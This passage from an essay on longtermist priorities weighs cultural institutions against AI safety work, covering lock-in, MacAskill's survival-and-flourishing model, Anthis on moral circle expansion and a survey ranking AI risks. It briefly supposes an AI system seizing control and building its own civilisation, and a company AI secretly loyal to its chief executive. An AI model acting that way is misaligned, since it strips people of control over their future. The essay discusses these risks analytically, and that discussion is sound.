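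A government would not need all of this at the start. It might secure its power for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it would have a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years. But a government with a steady 1% chance of losing power each year would have practically no chance of lasting that long. So the argument depends on whether AI would keep reducing the yearly risk.

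Hutchinson is unsure that AGI would lead to lock-in. New technology has often upset the powerful, and AGI would bring new inventions unusually quickly. Forethought expects the upheaval to end eventually and society to settle into a stable state. Even if that is right, a government would first have to survive the upheaval. The evidence for lock-in is also mostly theoretical, because nobody has seen an institution run by AGI.

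The constitution example also depends on alignment. Institutions could help decide which values the AGI should enforce, but their decision would matter only if engineers knew how to make the AGI enforce those values.

### Is extinction really a special case?

Forethought also disputes the idea that only extinction has lasting effects. If people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. If none did, Forethought thinks there is still roughly a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of space. With a 50% chance of each, the probability that nobody would replace humanity is

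0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much for the very long run. These probabilities are guesses, and someone who thinks intelligent life is extremely rare would reject them.

Forethought's point about AI takeover is more important for alignment. An AI system that seized control would probably build a civilisation of its own. A longtermist who says that preventing this improves the far future has to judge that people would do better with the future than the AI system would. That longtermist can't then dismiss efforts to improve human institutions merely because they also require a guess about which of two civilisations would be better, though the guess about takeover may still be much easier to make.

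### A future that survives but falls short

The philosopher William MacAskill uses a simple model to argue that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the problem into "Surviving", which means avoiding extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, and "Flourishing", which means making the future better if we do. The expected value of the future is

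V = S × F,

where S is the probability of surviving and F is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best we could achieve.

In his example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so V is 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise V to 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Ensuring that any surviving civilisation achieved the best possible future would raise V to 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

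The factor of 36 depends heavily on the low value of F. MacAskill says his own views are close to these figures. He argues that a society without today's obvious flaws might still achieve only a small fraction of what is possible. One of Hutchinson's readers contrasts this "fussy" view with an "easygoing" one, on which survivors would achieve most of what matters by default. If F were 90%, falling short would cost less than half as much as failing to survive:

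(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.44.

Neither view follows from evidence about AI. Someone who thinks a world of happy, free people would be nearly as good as possible will probably not accept MacAskill's 10%.

### Newspapers, universities and museums

The factor of 36 compares two whole problems, and a donor can solve only a tiny part of either. If $1 million removes one millionth of the threat to survival, the same money would have to remove one 36-millionth of the shortfall in flourishing to do as much good. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to influence, and calls this the strongest argument against his approach. He claims only that flourishing and survival are of roughly comparable priority, not that flourishing deserves higher priority.

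"Flourishing" also covers much more than culture. His suggestions include preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, and deciding what rights digital minds should have.

The press has the clearest role. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says investigative journalists can expose bad behaviour by AI companies and politicians, and so influence who makes the important decisions as AI advances. A reporter who revealed that a company had built an AI system secretly loyal to its chief executive might help prevent a permanent dictatorship. The effect could last even if the newspaper closed a year later, because the dictatorship would never have begun.

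Universities could help societies make better decisions together, but research alone may not be enough. Forethought notes that scholars have spent decades designing voting systems that are better than those most democracies use, but hardly any major institution has adopted them. People who hold power under the current rules have little reason to change them. A university that wanted to affect the long run would therefore have to persuade governments to use its research.

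The case for museums is the hardest to make. To affect the very long-run future, a museum would have to influence the values people hold when lock-in occurs, or preserve ideas that would otherwise be missing from the choice. Either is possible, and even a small cultural influence could be valuable, since raising F by one percentage point in the example is worth as much as raising S by eight. But it is hard to see how anyone could show that a museum had raised F.

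### Wider moral concern or alignment

Jacy Reese Anthis makes the closest comparison between cultural change and alignment. He co-founded the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to care about more kinds of beings. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) tentatively favours work to widen people's moral concern over work on alignment. He fears that a powerful civilisation could create huge numbers of minds, including artificial ones, and use them for labour or entertainment without caring whether they suffer. An AI system that did exactly what its designers wanted could help a civilisation do this.

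He argues that widening moral concern could therefore make more difference than preventing extinction. If the best future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −1, preventing extinction can gain at most 1, while changing people's values could gain up to 2. Anthis considers this a weak argument, because a factor of two is small compared with the other uncertainties and an AI system that escaped human control might also cause suffering.

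The opposing argument Anthis finds most persuasive is that technical research is probably easier than changing society. Alignment also had a better track record when he wrote, and it might need to be solved only once, whereas later generations could abandon a moral reform. He thinks lock-in might remove much of this last difference, because AI could make values permanent too.

In 2018 he knew of only one organisation in the effective altruism movement, his own, that was explicitly working to widen moral concern for the sake of the far future. He warns that such judgements rest mostly on intuition and are easily biased. His own position could bias him, although he says he supported other causes first, including alignment.

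His argument is about values, so it supports a novel or an exhibition only if the work changes whom people care about. Surveying visitors to an exhibition on animal minds just afterwards and again a year later could show whether it had changed this, but not whether the change would affect how people treated artificial minds in a thousand years.

### What longtermists now emphasise

Hutchinson thinks many longtermists now pay more attention than they did a decade ago to risks that would not kill everyone, especially extreme concentration of power. She suggests three good reasons for this shift. Alignment looks more promising than some people feared, because AI systems understand human requests quite well. AI is advancing fast enough that governments may struggle to keep up, but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it. She also thinks American government is in a worse state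 than longtermists might have expected at this stage.

She also suggests explanations for the change that would not justify it. For example, power struggles at AI companies have made the danger of concentrated power vivid, and people with no interest in the far future can support work to prevent it. She therefore doesn't treat the change as strong evidence that the new priorities are right.

In a 2025 essay on effective altruism in the age of AGI, MacAskill urged the movement to work on a wider range of problems that AGI could raise. Replying to Hutchinson, he estimated a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation. He thought people could predict the effects of only some such events.

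He also reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting on existential security. He asked people to rank nine problems by imagining where they would send one highly capable person.

| Problem | Rank |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled concentration of human power | 1 |
| Misaligned AI that seeks power | 2 |
| AI's effects on shared knowledge, coordination and decision-making | 3 (tied) |
| Governance after AGI | 3 (tied) |
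| Biological risks | 5 |
| The character of AI systems | 6 |
| The welfare and rights of AI systems | 7 |
| Acausal trade, or cooperation without contact | 8 |
| Governance of space | 9 |

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that those who chose to respond may not have been typical even of the people at the meeting. The ranking shows that some people who think about existential risk take AI's effects on knowledge seriously. It doesn't show that they would fund libraries, because the category could include AI tools for forecasting or checking facts. Allocating a talented person is also different from allocating money, and none of the nine options was culture.

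Longtermists may not have shifted their spending to match the change in their interests. MacAskill estimates that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put roughly ten to a hundred times more money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety than into preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

### Time to think before choosing

A society that doesn't know which values should last could try to postpone the choice. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then take time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's similar idea, "viatopia", is a state of society from which people can reach a very good future without knowing in advance what it looks like.

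This gives public-interest and cultural institutions a more definite purpose. People would need archives to learn what earlier societies had tried, and universities and newspapers where they could argue about it. Museums could contribute to the discussion too, but protecting it would take courts or treaties strong enough to stop one country from settling the matter by force while everyone else was still thinking.

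Forethought suggests giving new laws and institutions an expiry date, so that people have to choose them again. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members opened new negotiations five years later and brought a permanent settlement into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

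Expiry dates would make lock-in less likely, but would also give opponents a regular chance to abolish a good institution. Postponing a decision helps only if the people who finally make it choose well. Anthis makes this objection to the common argument that humanity should survive to keep its options open, since survival keeps bad options open too. The people in charge of a long reflection might also decide never to end it, and rule in its name.

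### Protecting a culture may also protect its mistakes

Even if AI made it possible to preserve a culture, few people can tell which parts deserve it. Forethought suggests that the American founders may end up influencing the far future, if the United States leads in AI and builds its liberal values into lasting institutions. But their constitution also protected slavery, and Americans were able to abolish it only by amending the constitution. An AGI loyal to the original text might have prevented that amendment.

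Forethought fears a similar mistake today. Moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without all of their parents' convictions, so people who could design their successors to share their own values might preserve errors that their grandchildren would otherwise have noticed. Anthis adds that many people from the past would dislike how morality has changed since their time, so a culture's approval of its own values is weak evidence that they are right.

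History is also a poor guide to which cultural changes will last. Some of the clearest examples of lasting change involve destruction. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It seems easier to end a tradition for good than to make one last. This is a reason to prevent irreversible losses, but it offers little guidance on how to spread a better idea.

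One response is to protect variety and the ability to change rather than any particular set of values. Forethought favours a world in which people with different moral views keep some power and can argue, compromise and learn from one another. A museum that showed visitors how respectable people once defended slavery would fit this aim better than one that presented its country's traditions as beyond criticism. This approach is less risky than fixing one culture in place, but it is not neutral, because someone still has to decide whether a movement that wants to silence everyone else should keep its share of power.

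### Culture for its own sake

All of these arguments treat culture as a means to a better future. Many people think it is also worth keeping for its own sake. When the last speaker of a language dies, the world loses that language's jokes, songs and way of describing things. On this view, the loss is bad even if everyone who might have spoken the language lives just as well with another one, and whether or not it affects anyone's safety.

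This view does not depend on solving the persistence problem. A play that moves an audience tonight is worth performing even if nobody remembers it in 50 years. A tradition can deserve protection even if it does not reduce the risk of extinction. It may also be part of what makes a future good, and losing it would then lower F directly. Someone who held this view could still object to a future in which people were safe and comfortable but had replaced every existing language and art form with ones an AI system had designed to please them.

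But culture can be valuable in itself without outweighing everything else. A donor who wants to help record a dying language would still have to compare that with preventing blindness, as in Singer's argument about the museum wing. Donors could reasonably disagree, because there is no agreed way to weigh a language against someone's sight. The view that culture is valuable in itself gives a reason to support it even if AI poses no danger to it, so that view alone does not show that the money should come from an AI safety fund.
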